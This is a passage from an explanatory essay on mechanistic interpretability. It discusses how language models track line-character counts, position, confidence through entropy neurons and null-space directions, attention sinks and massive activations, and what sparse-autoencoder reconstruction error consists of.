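Sun and colleagues ran a small experiment on a paragraph latent in layer 5. When they inserted extra line breaks into a paragraph, purely as formatting, the latent didn't respond as if a new paragraph had begun. Distance from the last newline is therefore only a rough measure of what the latent tracks. Correlation could not have shown this, because the two go together in ordinary text. The experiment only concerns what information the direction carries, and Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses any of their position latents.

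### Counting characters to the end of a line

There is much better evidence that models use another kind of position, the number of characters since the last line break. Lines in source code, old emails and court rulings often break at a fixed width. To predict these breaks, a model needs the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word, none of which is marked in its tokens.

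In the Anthropic study *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In their main example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the line has to break. If the next word were "tin", the total would be 46 and the word would fit. For the wider analysis, they removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

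A linear probe on an early layer predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which means that it accounted for 98.5% of the variance. It would be natural to conclude that the model stores the count along one direction. Instead, when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. (A manifold, in the study's title, is a smooth shape such as this curve.)

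A curve that bends through six dimensions is a reasonable compromise. It keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without very large values, though it causes some interference between counts that are far apart. On a straight line, 150 counts would either crowd together or need enormous values at the far end, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for latents for the count with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers. Ten of its 10 million latents cover the curve in overlapping stretches. At most counts, two of them were active, and their relative strengths gave the position between them. On the word "called" in the example, one latent for counts of about 35 to 55 and another for about 45 to 65 were both active. A reconstruction from these ten latents alone followed the curve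 closely, with slight kinks.

The width of the line has a similar curve, which the model keeps on the newline tokens. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two. A simplified version with a circle shows how. Let a count of $i$ be a point at an angle of $2i$ degrees, and a width of $k$ a point at $2k$ degrees. If a head turns the counts by a further 10°, the dot product of the two is

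$$\cos\big(2(i + 5 - k)^\circ\big)$$

The product of the count and width representations is largest at a count of 45 for lines of 50 characters and at 75 for lines of 80, so the head attends strongly to the newline when about five characters remain, whatever the width. If count and width were represented as plain numbers on a line, their product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking shortly before the line ends.

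The real heads do much the same with the real curves. Gurnee and colleagues found that the probe directions for count and width had a cosine of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream. After the boundary head transformed them, the best-matching pairs had a cosine of nearly 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this pattern. A single boundary head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model uses several with different offsets, and their combined output gives the number remaining. Later in the model, this number and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

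The count also comes from many heads. Each attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is a rough estimate of the count, equal to the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, with a correction for long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer together give an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads over the first two layers give 0.97.

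Several of these results bear on the last three tests:

- Removing the six-dimensional subspace made predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. The model uses the count, and it uses it for a particular job.
- Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the count at the end of the example. From the activation they subtracted the average for the true count, 42, and added the average for another count. The model then broke the line, or didn't, in keeping with the new count. This is close to the swap that the third test asks for, since the new values are ones the model normally produces and only their match with the text is broken.
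- For the fourth test, they looked for text that would mislead the counting. In listings of changes to code, the string "@@" marks a place from which it can make sense to start counting afresh. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to "@@" instead. When Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the line length, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the break properly.

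Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had a moderate effect, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted this prediction mostly resembled code or delimiters, and the disruption tended to be greater when the string drew more attention away from the preceding newline. The natural explanation is that the model measured the line from the wrong place and then acted correctly on the wrong length. Using a probe to read the length from the activations before and after inserting "@@" would give more direct evidence than the attention patterns. Even so, this signal comes closer to passing all four tests than any other dense signal discussed so far.

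T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same thing in models anyone can download. A linear probe for the count reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 predicted 20% of line breaks correctly and the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 64%, so size wasn't the main factor. T-Tech suspects that the training data made the difference. The probes are correlational. Also, all the lines were 150 characters wide, so the characters used and the characters remaining always added up to about the same total, and the results don't show which of the two numbers these models keep.

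### One curve, many latents

The line-break latents would have been easy to dismiss. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of latents vaguely connected with newlines and couldn't tell them apart by reading examples. They saw the differences only when they plotted the latents against the character count on artificially wrapped text. A latent for counts of 35 to 55 fires on whatever words are in the middle of a line. Those words have nothing else in common, so a reader who doesn't count characters will find no pattern. T-Tech likewise found that automatic labels for position latents often sounded plausible but missed their connection with position.

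A curve can also produce latents that are harder to interpret than these. Suppose a model tracks position in 120-token texts by moving a point once round a circle, 3° per token. An SAE covers the circle with three latents, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and each fires when the point is within 60° of its direction. All three are dense because each fires on about a third of tokens. The second and third cover continuous stretches in the middle of the text, but the first fires on roughly the first 20 tokens and the last 20. Someone labelling it from examples might call it a latent for greetings and farewells, or fail to find a label.

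Position fully determines when this latent fires, but its rank correlation with position is about zero because its activation falls and then rises again as position increases. Sun and colleagues' test would miss it, and so would their antipodality score, since no two of the three directions are opposites. Some of the dense latents they couldn't explain might therefore be pieces of a curve, for position or for some other simple quantity.

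Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that SAEs break up curves in messy ways. They studied quantities such as temperature, years and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, with five types of SAE. An SAE could use a small fixed group of latents that fire together and span the space the curve lies in, or it could cover the curve with latents that each fire on a small part of it. The SAEs they trained fell between the two, using more latents than the curve has dimensions, with considerable overlap. For years, most of the SAEs learned some latents for the decade and others for the final digit. A final-digit latent might fire on 1907, 1917 and 1927, which looks arbitrary unless the latent is viewed alongside its neighbours.

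Comparing when latents fired helped show which ones belonged to the same curve, while comparing their directions did not. This worked especially well with a statistical model that separates direct links between latents from indirect ones. That model recovered known curves without labels and found a new one, for degrees of uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call this grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once make the groups less clear.

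They also suggest that curves explain why SAEs with different random seeds learn different latents, since there are many equally good ways to cut a curve. The character count seems to be an exception. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes cut it in much the same places, perhaps because the start of the line fixes one end. Position in a document also has a fixed start, so its latents may be similarly stable. But even the count latents split to some extent. Of three that covered counts of about 20 to 45, one fired at all line widths, one fired more on wide lines and one fired more on lines that were about to end.

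The ten count latents do describe one quantity, but in a needlessly complicated way. The curve is the better candidate for what the model represents, and each latent has content only as part of that curve.

### Position or address?

The line count is a good example of representation partly because it has a specific function. A context-tracking direction, such as the one Sun and colleagues show in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, is harder to judge. It carries information about how far the text has gone, so it passes the first test. An ablation would show whether the model uses it. For the third test, one could swap its values between tokens at different positions, say the 100th and the 900th, and compare the damage with the damage from swapping values between different texts at the same position. If only the swaps between positions do harm, the model depends on the direction's value matching the token's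 position.

Misrepresentation needs an error that arises from the text, not one the experimenter writes in. Moving the start-of-text marker might produce such an error. When Ruscio and colleagues moved it from position 0 to position 8 in Llama and Mistral models, the heavy attention that the first token normally receives moved with it. A marker placed in the middle of a text might make the context direction return to its early values. But that wouldn't clearly be a mistake, because the marker normally means that a text is beginning, and the direction might correctly represent the distance from the last marker.

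A fairer test would use a passage deep in a document that reads like an opening, such as a quoted letter with a date and a greeting. The direction might fall to its early values there, and the model's predictions might become those it makes at the start of a text. If restoring the correct value then repaired the predictions, that would be strong evidence that the direction had misrepresented position. If the direction still tracked position correctly, the passage would have failed to cause an error, and one would have to try others. If the direction fell but the predictions stayed the same, it would probably be a by-product.

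Those who think such directions represent position can point out that position is a fact about the input, just like its topic or language. The model could get it wrong, and the line count shows that a model can use such a fact in detail. A direction can be active on every token and still represent position, just as a thermometer always has a reading and still measures temperature.

On the other side, a model may use position only to keep other pieces of information apart, as a cloakroom uses numbered tickets that match coats to hooks without describing the coats. *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, a post on interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's website about how models might track the positions of words, suggests that a model might do this because a position can take fewer bits to specify than a word. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", GPT-2 small has to continue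 with "Mary", and part of the mechanism passes on the position of the right name as well as the name itself. One bit is enough to specify which of the two positions is right, whereas specifying one of a thousand names takes about ten.

A ticket has some content. If the mechanism passed on the second place in this sentence, the model would answer "John", and one could say that the signal had wrongly picked out John as the recipient. But the signal would then represent which name to use, and position would only be the code for that name.

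One way to test whether a model uses a direction only to tell positions apart, or to judge how far the text has gone, would be to scramble the values along it. Each value would be replaced with another, using the same substitution throughout the text, so that distinct positions stay distinct but lose their order. A model that used the values only as labels should do as well as before, apart from any harm done by the unusual sequence. A model that used them to judge how far the text had gone should do worse. Arbitrary labels could not replace the line count, because a boundary head depends on 45 being close to 50. In Gemma 2, some heads could use a value along a context-tracking direction as a label while others use the same value to judge distance through the text.

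## Do directions that adjust confidence and attention stand for anything?

Unlike directions that track position, some dense directions match nothing a reader can check in the text. They seem to control how confident the model's predictions are, or where an attention head attends when there is no useful information for it to retrieve. These are the best candidates for housekeeping directions.

### How added length lowers confidence

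A model turns its final activation into a prediction in three steps. First it normalises the activation, which means rescaling it to a standard length. In Gemma and Llama models the basic rule is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. (GPT-2's version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean.) Next, the unembedding matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Finally, the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities.

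The unembedding matrix amplifies some directions more than others. Singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the matrix amplifies each one. In GPT-2 small, the amplification drops almost to zero for about a dozen of the 768 directions. These directions span a near-null space, where an activation can change a lot with little direct effect on any token's score. But the change still affects the activation's length, and the normalisation divides everything by that length.

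Take a toy model with four dimensions and a vocabulary of three words. The scores for "tea", "coffee" and "soup" are three times the first, second and third coordinates after normalisation, and the fourth coordinate affects no score. Adding 12 along the fourth direction has these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (4, 3, 0, 0) | (4, 3, 0, 12) |
| Length | 5 | 13 |
| Normalised activation | (1.6, 1.2, 0, 0) | (0.62, 0.46, 0, 1.85) |
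| Scores | 4.8, 3.6, 0 | 1.85, 1.38, 0 |
| Probabilities | 76%, 23%, 1% | 56%, 35%, 9% |
| Entropy | 0.83 bits | 1.31 bits |

"Tea" is still the most likely word, but the model gives it a lower probability. If the model had kept dividing by the old length of 5, the scores would not have changed. Researchers can therefore test for this mechanism by removing a direction twice, once letting the normalisation adjust and once freezing its scale. If freezing the scale makes the effect much smaller, the direction was acting mainly by changing the length the model divides by.

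### Entropy neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, traced this mechanism to a few neurons in the last layer. A neuron here is one entry in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. It adds a fixed direction to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Researchers had already noticed that some final-layer neurons in GPT-2 have large output weights but barely affect any token's score. Training penalises large weights, so they are unlikely to persist unless they reduce the model's errors in some other way.

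Stolfo and colleagues fixed six of these "entropy neurons" at their average values, one at a time, and measured how much the model's loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the normalisation scale made a large difference for the entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect, but no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. All six entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively to the near-null space. Similar neurons appear in Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and two Pythia models.

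The strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 small hedges the model's predictions. It raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it much more when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose it flattens a prediction, lowering the top token's probability from 90% to 80% and raising an unlikely token's from 0.1% to 1%. The loss rises by 0.17 bits if the top token is correct and falls by 3.3 bits if the unlikely token is correct. With these numbers, hedging lowers the average loss whenever the model is wrong more than about one time in twenty.

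To see what activates the neuron, Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens of text followed by an exact copy. The model's predictions became much more confident in the copy, because induction heads, a type of attention head, find the earlier occurrence of a token and predict whatever followed it. The entropy neuron became more active there and partly offset the extra confidence. When they capped its activity at its average over the first 100 tokens, entropy fell by up to 70%. When they disabled three induction heads, the neuron's activity dropped almost to its earlier level.

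Models can also adjust their confidence by changing token scores directly. Stolfo and colleagues found "token frequency neurons" in Pythia 410M, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. The output of these neurons is clearly about how common each token is. Almost none of an entropy neuron's output passes through the unembedding, so if the neuron represents anything, it must do so through when and how strongly it activates.

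### Null-space latents

If a model puts a lot of length into the near-null space, an SAE has to reconstruct it. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for latents that detect it in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent they measured how much of its detecting direction $e_i$ lies in the ten directions that the unembedding amplifies least:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\|U_{10}^{\top} e_i\|}{\|e_i\|}$$

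The columns of $U_{10}$ are those ten directions. Of the roughly 16,000 latents, 99.6% scored below 0.2. Sun and colleagues called the remaining 0.4% null-space-aligned. Three quarters of these are dense, and those make up 40% of the layer's dense latents, twice the share of the first-letter latents.

The cut-off of 0.2 is lenient. It is well above the score of about 0.07 that a random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would get, but a latent that scores 0.2 has only 4% of its squared length in the near-null space. Many latents in this class could also do something else.

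These directions are hard to label in the usual ways because their activations follow no clear pattern in the text and the tokens they promote are mostly odd ones that rarely appeared in training. Sun and colleagues instead ablated the latents that scored above 0.3, taking one from each antipodal pair, and measured how the entropy of the model's predictions changed. Some changed it far more than 50 randomly chosen latents did. The latent with the largest effect belongs to a pair whose combined activation closely follows the output entropy. Ablating the pair lowered entropy, as removing length should, and the change was much smaller when the normalisation scale was frozen. So the model probably uses this direction to adjust its confidence through length.

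Other null-space latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that these may track attention sinks, the tokens that heads attend to by default. But there are no attention heads after the last layer, so any sink signal these latents carry there is left over from earlier layers and would by then be a by-product.

### Why heads attend to the first token

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) linked the near-null space to attention sinks by studying the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least in Llama 2 models. Cancedda called signals there "dark", by analogy with dark matter in astronomy, but they are unrelated to the "dark matter" that SAEs fail to reconstruct. The original guess was that a model might store long-range information in this subspace, where it wouldn't interfere with the next token, but the experiments pointed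 to attention sinks instead.

A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. If a head gives 100 tokens equal scores of 0, it mixes a hundredth of each into the current token. If the first token has a score of 8 and the rest stay at 0, the first token gets about 97% of the attention. The head's output is then close to zero, as long as it copies almost nothing from the first token. If a relevant token appears with a score of 12, that token gets about 98% of the attention, so the head copies mainly from it.

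Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that works much like this. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text marker, from which it copies very little. They found that about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks. A 2026 survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers*, defines a sink as a token that gets a lot of attention but contributes little.

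Barbero and colleagues think the main benefit of attending to the start-of-text marker is that it stops tokens from mixing too much. Each layer of attention blends tokens together, and in a deep model with a long text they could become hard to tell apart. When the researchers changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B without the marker than with it.

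In some cases a sink is unavoidable. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considers a model that has to output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. With a single layer of ordinary attention, the model can avoid a sink only if ordinary tokens contribute nothing when it attends to them, but then it can't output their average at the trigger. So at every position without a trigger, it must put nearly all of its attention on the first token. If the attention weights don't have to add up to 1, a model can set them all to zero, and Ran-Milo proves that one such design solves the task without a sink.

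### A vector with its content removed

In many models the first token also carries massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early blocks write these extreme values, which stay in the residual stream through most of the model until late blocks cancel them with opposite values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that they appear abruptly in one layer. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary triggered these values when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. Full stops and newlines can also trigger them, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves, as the first token has to.

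The normalisation then turns these tokens into almost the same vector. If the toy activation had 1,200 in its fourth coordinate instead of 12, normalisation would turn it into (0.007, 0.005, 0, 2). Any other values of similar size in the first three coordinates would also shrink to nearly zero, so the heads receive almost the same input whichever word came first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the result as an implicit parameter of the model. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) similarly concludes that the first token's keys act as biases, or constant terms.

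Cancedda ran an experiment close to a swap test. Deleting the dark part of every activation after an early layer of Llama 2 13B raised the loss sharply, but exchanging the dark parts between tokens at the same position in different texts did not. The exchange didn't change the first token, since its activation is the same in every text. Deleting the dark part of the first token alone was enough to raise the loss sharply.

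This is strong evidence for housekeeping. The model depends heavily on the first token's dark vector, but that vector is the same whatever text follows, so it can't carry information about that text. The dark parts on other tokens vary, but exchanging them did no comparable harm. They could still encode position, since the exchange kept position fixed, and a small effect such as adjusting confidence might not show up in the average loss.

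One could argue that the vector represents the fact that its token comes first, since it carries that information, as first-token latents do. But this depends on whether heads use the vector because it marks the start of a text or just because it gives them somewhere harmless to put their attention. Models with a different place to put that attention can help to answer this.

### Removing the sinks

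Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to each attention head. The gate computes numbers between 0 and 1 from the current token's activation and multiplies the head's output by them, so it can switch the head off without a sink. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average of each layer's largest activation fell from 1,053 to 94. The model also predicted text better, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. A version with one number per head, which added only 1.6 million parameters, did nearly as well.

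Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to find out which changes matter. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and the sink ratio measures how many heads have a sink:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalise block outputs, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
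| Fixed gate for each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Gate for each head, computed from the activation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Massive activations can nearly disappear while the sinks remain, and sinks can become rare while the activations grow tenfold. These changes did not make the model worse at predicting text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a small pilot study, also found that a gate halved the largest activations without a matching fall in attention to the sinks. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) suggests a possible reason why large activations and sinks usually occur together. Training signals from many later tokens pass through the one token they all attend to, which may push its activations to extremes, and a gate weakens those signals.

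Being replaceable isn't enough to show that sinks represent nothing. If a manufacturer replaced a thermostat's temperature estimate with a metal strip that bends in the heat, the house would be just as warm, but the estimate would still have been a representation. It matters more what information the replacement needs. A fixed parameter can't carry information about the text, so if one can do a direction's job, the job didn't require that information.

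By this measure, massive activations are a strong candidate for housekeeping. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models have a learned sink, a fixed target for attention that belongs to no token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models have neither attention sinks on real tokens nor massive activations. The learned sink has no position, so the attention heads evidently didn't need their default target to mark the start of the text. However, there is no otherwise identical GPT-OSS model without the learned sink, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding it hurt performance.

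In the 7B models, fixed gates and gates that depended only on position left most of the sinks in place, but gates computed from the activation removed them. So a head needs information about the context to determine when to use the sink and add little to the output, and something in the current token's activation has to supply that information. For the apostrophe head, it is whether the previous token was an apostrophe. The signals that send attention to the first token therefore represent facts about the text, even though the vector on that token may only help the model operate.

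Sinks on later tokens may also carry information. *Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes that such a sink catches the attention of the tokens after it and tags them by adding its own value to each. In the head the paper examines, tokens clustered by the sink they attended to, and the clusters persisted into deeper layers. The paper accepts the earlier explanations for the first token, so the two accounts are compatible, but a researcher who found a "sink latent" would still have to check which kind of sink it tracked.

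### Large values on almost every token

Massive activations are rare, but Qiu, Huang and colleagues describe a related dense pattern they call residual sinks, in which a few fixed dimensions have large values on nearly every token. Residual sinks persist in GPT-OSS and in Qwen3-Next, a model with gated attention, so they don't depend on attention sinks.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue that residual sinks work like the fourth coordinate in the toy example, but throughout the model. The large value makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the other dimensions. The model then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, usually close to 1. In one of their models, the weight for the residual-sink dimension fell as low as 0.004, which almost erases the large value after it has shrunk the others.

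Capping every activation at 10 during training slightly raised the loss in models with gated attention, where residual sinks are the main outliers left. In ordinary models, a cap of 100 made training fail. But when Qiu, Huang and colleagues gave a gated-attention model a fixed, learned multiplier for each dimension before the normalisation, the largest activation dropped from 2,800 to 640 and the loss improved slightly. A gate after each normalisation reduced the largest activation to 430 and improved the loss a little more.

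The fixed multiplier shows that most of the large values' size was unnecessary. It still multiplies whatever value the dimension has, so it doesn't replace the large values with a constant. The further gain from the gate could mean that the model benefits from a scale that changes with the context, or just that a gate is a more flexible component.

An SAE's offset could supply a perfectly constant value, so the SAE might need latents only for variation around that value. This might explain some of the dense latents that resemble the offset. One could test this by checking whether those latents write to the residual-sink dimensions, and whether they disappear in an SAE trained on a model with the extra gates.

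### A gauge of uncertainty or a volume control?

The entropy directions are harder to judge because their values change from token to token. The strongest pair in Gemma 2 2B closely follows the entropy of the output, but it also helps set that entropy, so the match alone doesn't show that the pair represents the model's own uncertainty. Similarly, the position of a dimmer switch matches the brightness of a lamp almost perfectly, although the switch doesn't measure light. A fairer test would compare the pair's values with the entropy the prediction would have had without the pair.

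The GPT-2 neuron doesn't fit the simplest version of this reading, because it becomes more active in repeated text, where the model is less uncertain. If it represents anything, a better guess is the risk of overconfidence, or the repetition itself. The experiment with the induction heads supports the second guess, and Stolfo and colleagues call it preliminary evidence that entropy neurons respond to an internal signal of repetition.

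The hedging results don't show that the neuron is active in the right places. Flattening a prediction makes the loss worse when the model is right and better when it is badly wrong, even if the flattening happens at random. The ablation results don't show it either, because Stolfo and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss, which doesn't distinguish improvements from deteriorations.

Swapping the direction's values between tokens would be a better test. In the hedging example, flattening a prediction that is wrong one time in a hundred raises the loss by about 0.14 bits on average, while flattening one that is wrong one time in five lowers it by about 0.53 bits. If the model matches the direction's value to its risk of error, swapping values between two such predictions should clearly raise the average loss. If the model is just a little too confident everywhere, it needs some extra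 activation length but no particular pattern across tokens, and the swap should barely raise the loss. The tokens should be at similar positions and have activations of similar length, so that the swap changes only how well the values match the risk of error.

If the swap does harm, the direction might represent the model's uncertainty or something about the text that makes it hard to predict. These usually go together, but a little extra training could separate them. It could teach the model the birthplace of an obscure mayor, for example, but not how to predict a fair coin toss. If the direction represents the model's uncertainty, the activation along it should then change on a sentence about the birthplace and stay the same on one about a coin toss. If it marks a kind of text, such as sentences about little-known people, the activation should stay the same on both.

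The direction might also be an instruction to make the prediction flatter. Small changes in its value make small changes in entropy, so its contribution is specific in Ward's sense. But in the last layer it can act only through the normalisation, which makes it a trigger by Ward's other condition. An earlier signal would be a better candidate for a directive representation if several later components acted on it. One could test this by blocking one of those components, such as an entropy neuron, and seeing whether the others compensated, for example by moving the prediction towards common words. If they produced about the same entropy, the signal would be specifying an outcome.

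Researchers could also change the architecture, training one model with a fixed, learned number that multiplies all its final scores and another that computes this number from the activation. If the entropy directions disappear in the first model, their values probably didn't need to vary. If they disappear only in the second, the model was using information that changes from token to token, and the case for calling them housekeeping would be much weaker.

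## What is the reconstruction error made of?

The reconstruction error has no fixed direction, so researchers can't remove or swap it as they can a known confidence direction. Some of the error may come from the SAE's own mistakes rather than from the model, so whether it represents anything depends first on where it comes from.

### Two meanings of "dark matter"

In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic used "dark matter" to mean features of a model that are too rare for an SAE to have learned. An SAE with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places, so Claude may have at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found. Olah compared SAEs to a telescope that shows fainter stars as it improves, and thought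 that some features might be too rare ever to extract.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" to mean all the variance that an SAE fails to reconstruct, whatever the cause. Most of a model's features could be dark matter in Olah's sense and still make up a small part of this error. Suppose the average squared distance of activations from their mean is 100, and each missing feature adds 5 to the squared error on one token in ten million. A million such features would add only 0.005 to the FVU. The error can also contain things that aren't features.

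### An error that doesn't shrink

If the error consisted only of missing features, it should approach zero as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on activations from GPT-4 and found that a different formula fitted better:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

Here $L$ is the FVU, $n$ is the number of latents in the dictionary and $k$ is the number active on each token. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on $n$. For $k = 128$, the formula gives:

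| Latents | Shrinking term | Constant term | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a constant term. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features or, in the extreme case, plain noise. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes their control experiment, in which they trained SAEs on random Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions. The error scaled roughly as dictionary size to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 small. Halving the error would require a dictionary about 14 times larger for GPT-2 small and about 34 million times larger for the noise, so the error from noise would look constant over any range of sizes that researchers can train.

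For the same reason, the formula can't distinguish an error that never shrinks from one that shrinks very slowly. According to the survey, a constant fitted to one training method also doesn't prove a limit for every method.

The size of the error also depends on which variance one counts. If a single direction holds 90% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses a quarter of the remaining variance has an FVU of only 0.025. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found an extreme case in Qwen 2.5 7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens, so this distortion probably affects their results less, at least for Llama.

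### How much of the error is linear?

Engels and colleagues asked whether one could predict an SAE's error from the activation it was trying to rebuild. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and proceeded as follows:

1. They collected about 247,000 activations $x$ and calculated the error $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$ for each.
2. On 150,000 of these, they found the matrix $B$ for which $Bx$, plus a constant offset, best predicts $e(x)$.
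3. On the remaining 97,000, they measured how much of the error's variance this prediction accounts for.

The predicted part $Bx$ is the linear error, and whatever remains is the nonlinear error. The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activations' variance that is still unexplained after adding the linear error back to the reconstruction:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx\big)$$

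Suppose, with made-up figures, that an SAE has an FVU of 0.25 and the linear map predicts half of its error. The linear and nonlinear parts are then 0.125 each. If a larger SAE has an FVU of 0.20 and the map predicts 37.5% of its error, the linear part falls to 0.075 but the nonlinear part stays at 0.125.

The real results were similar. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and it predicted less as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew if L0 stayed the same, and fell when L0 rose. In earlier and later layers, it seemed to fall somewhat with dictionary size too, but there were few SAEs to compare.

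Multiplying the FVU by the unpredicted share, as in the example, is only approximate for the real figures, because Engels and colleagues averaged the map's accuracy over all dimensions equally, although some dimensions contain more error than others. If one dimension has an error variance of 9, of which the map predicts 20%, and another has a variance of 1, of which it predicts 80%, the average is 50%, but the map predicts only 26% of the total variance.

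Missing features are an obvious source of linear error. If an SAE has no latent for a direction that nothing else uses, the error contains the activation's whole component along that direction, which a linear map can compute from the activation.

Despite its name, "nonlinear error" can come from ordinary features that the model stores along a single direction. Suppose such a feature has a strength of 0, 1 or 2 equally often, and its latent has a threshold of 1.5. The SAE reconstructs the 2 and drops the 1, so the errors are 0, 1 and 0. The best linear fit of error to strength is flat and predicts none of the variation in the error. All of that variation therefore counts as nonlinear error, although only the SAE's threshold is nonlinear.

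Engels and colleagues also used a linear probe to predict the squared length of the error, and it accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance. They explain this by the geometry of sparse features. For example, if two features are each either on or off, with vectors $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, the probe $(3, 2)$ gives 9 for the first alone, 4 for the second alone and 13 for both, which are exactly the squared lengths. An error full of missing features would therefore be expected to have a highly predictable length. But a predictable length isn't strong evidence of missing features, since a probe with thousands of dimensions could also learn which kinds of text an SAE handles badly for any other reason.

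Small and large SAEs tend to reconstruct the same tokens poorly. Engels and colleagues could predict a large SAE's squared error on each token quite well by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on that token by a constant.

### Three sources of error

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense term:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i + \text{Dense}(x)$$

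Each $y_i$ is the direction of a feature and $w_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. The dense term is everything that no small set of directions can capture. It might be noise, or features that the model stores nonlinearly.

Dense latents describe something different from the dense term, despite the similar name. A dense latent describes a quantity that varies along one direction, so it uses only one active latent per token. A dense term spread over 500 directions might need hundreds of active latents on every token, and an SAE with an L0 of 60 has to leave most of it out.

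If the SAE learns the first $m$ features, and learns them imperfectly, its error has three parts:

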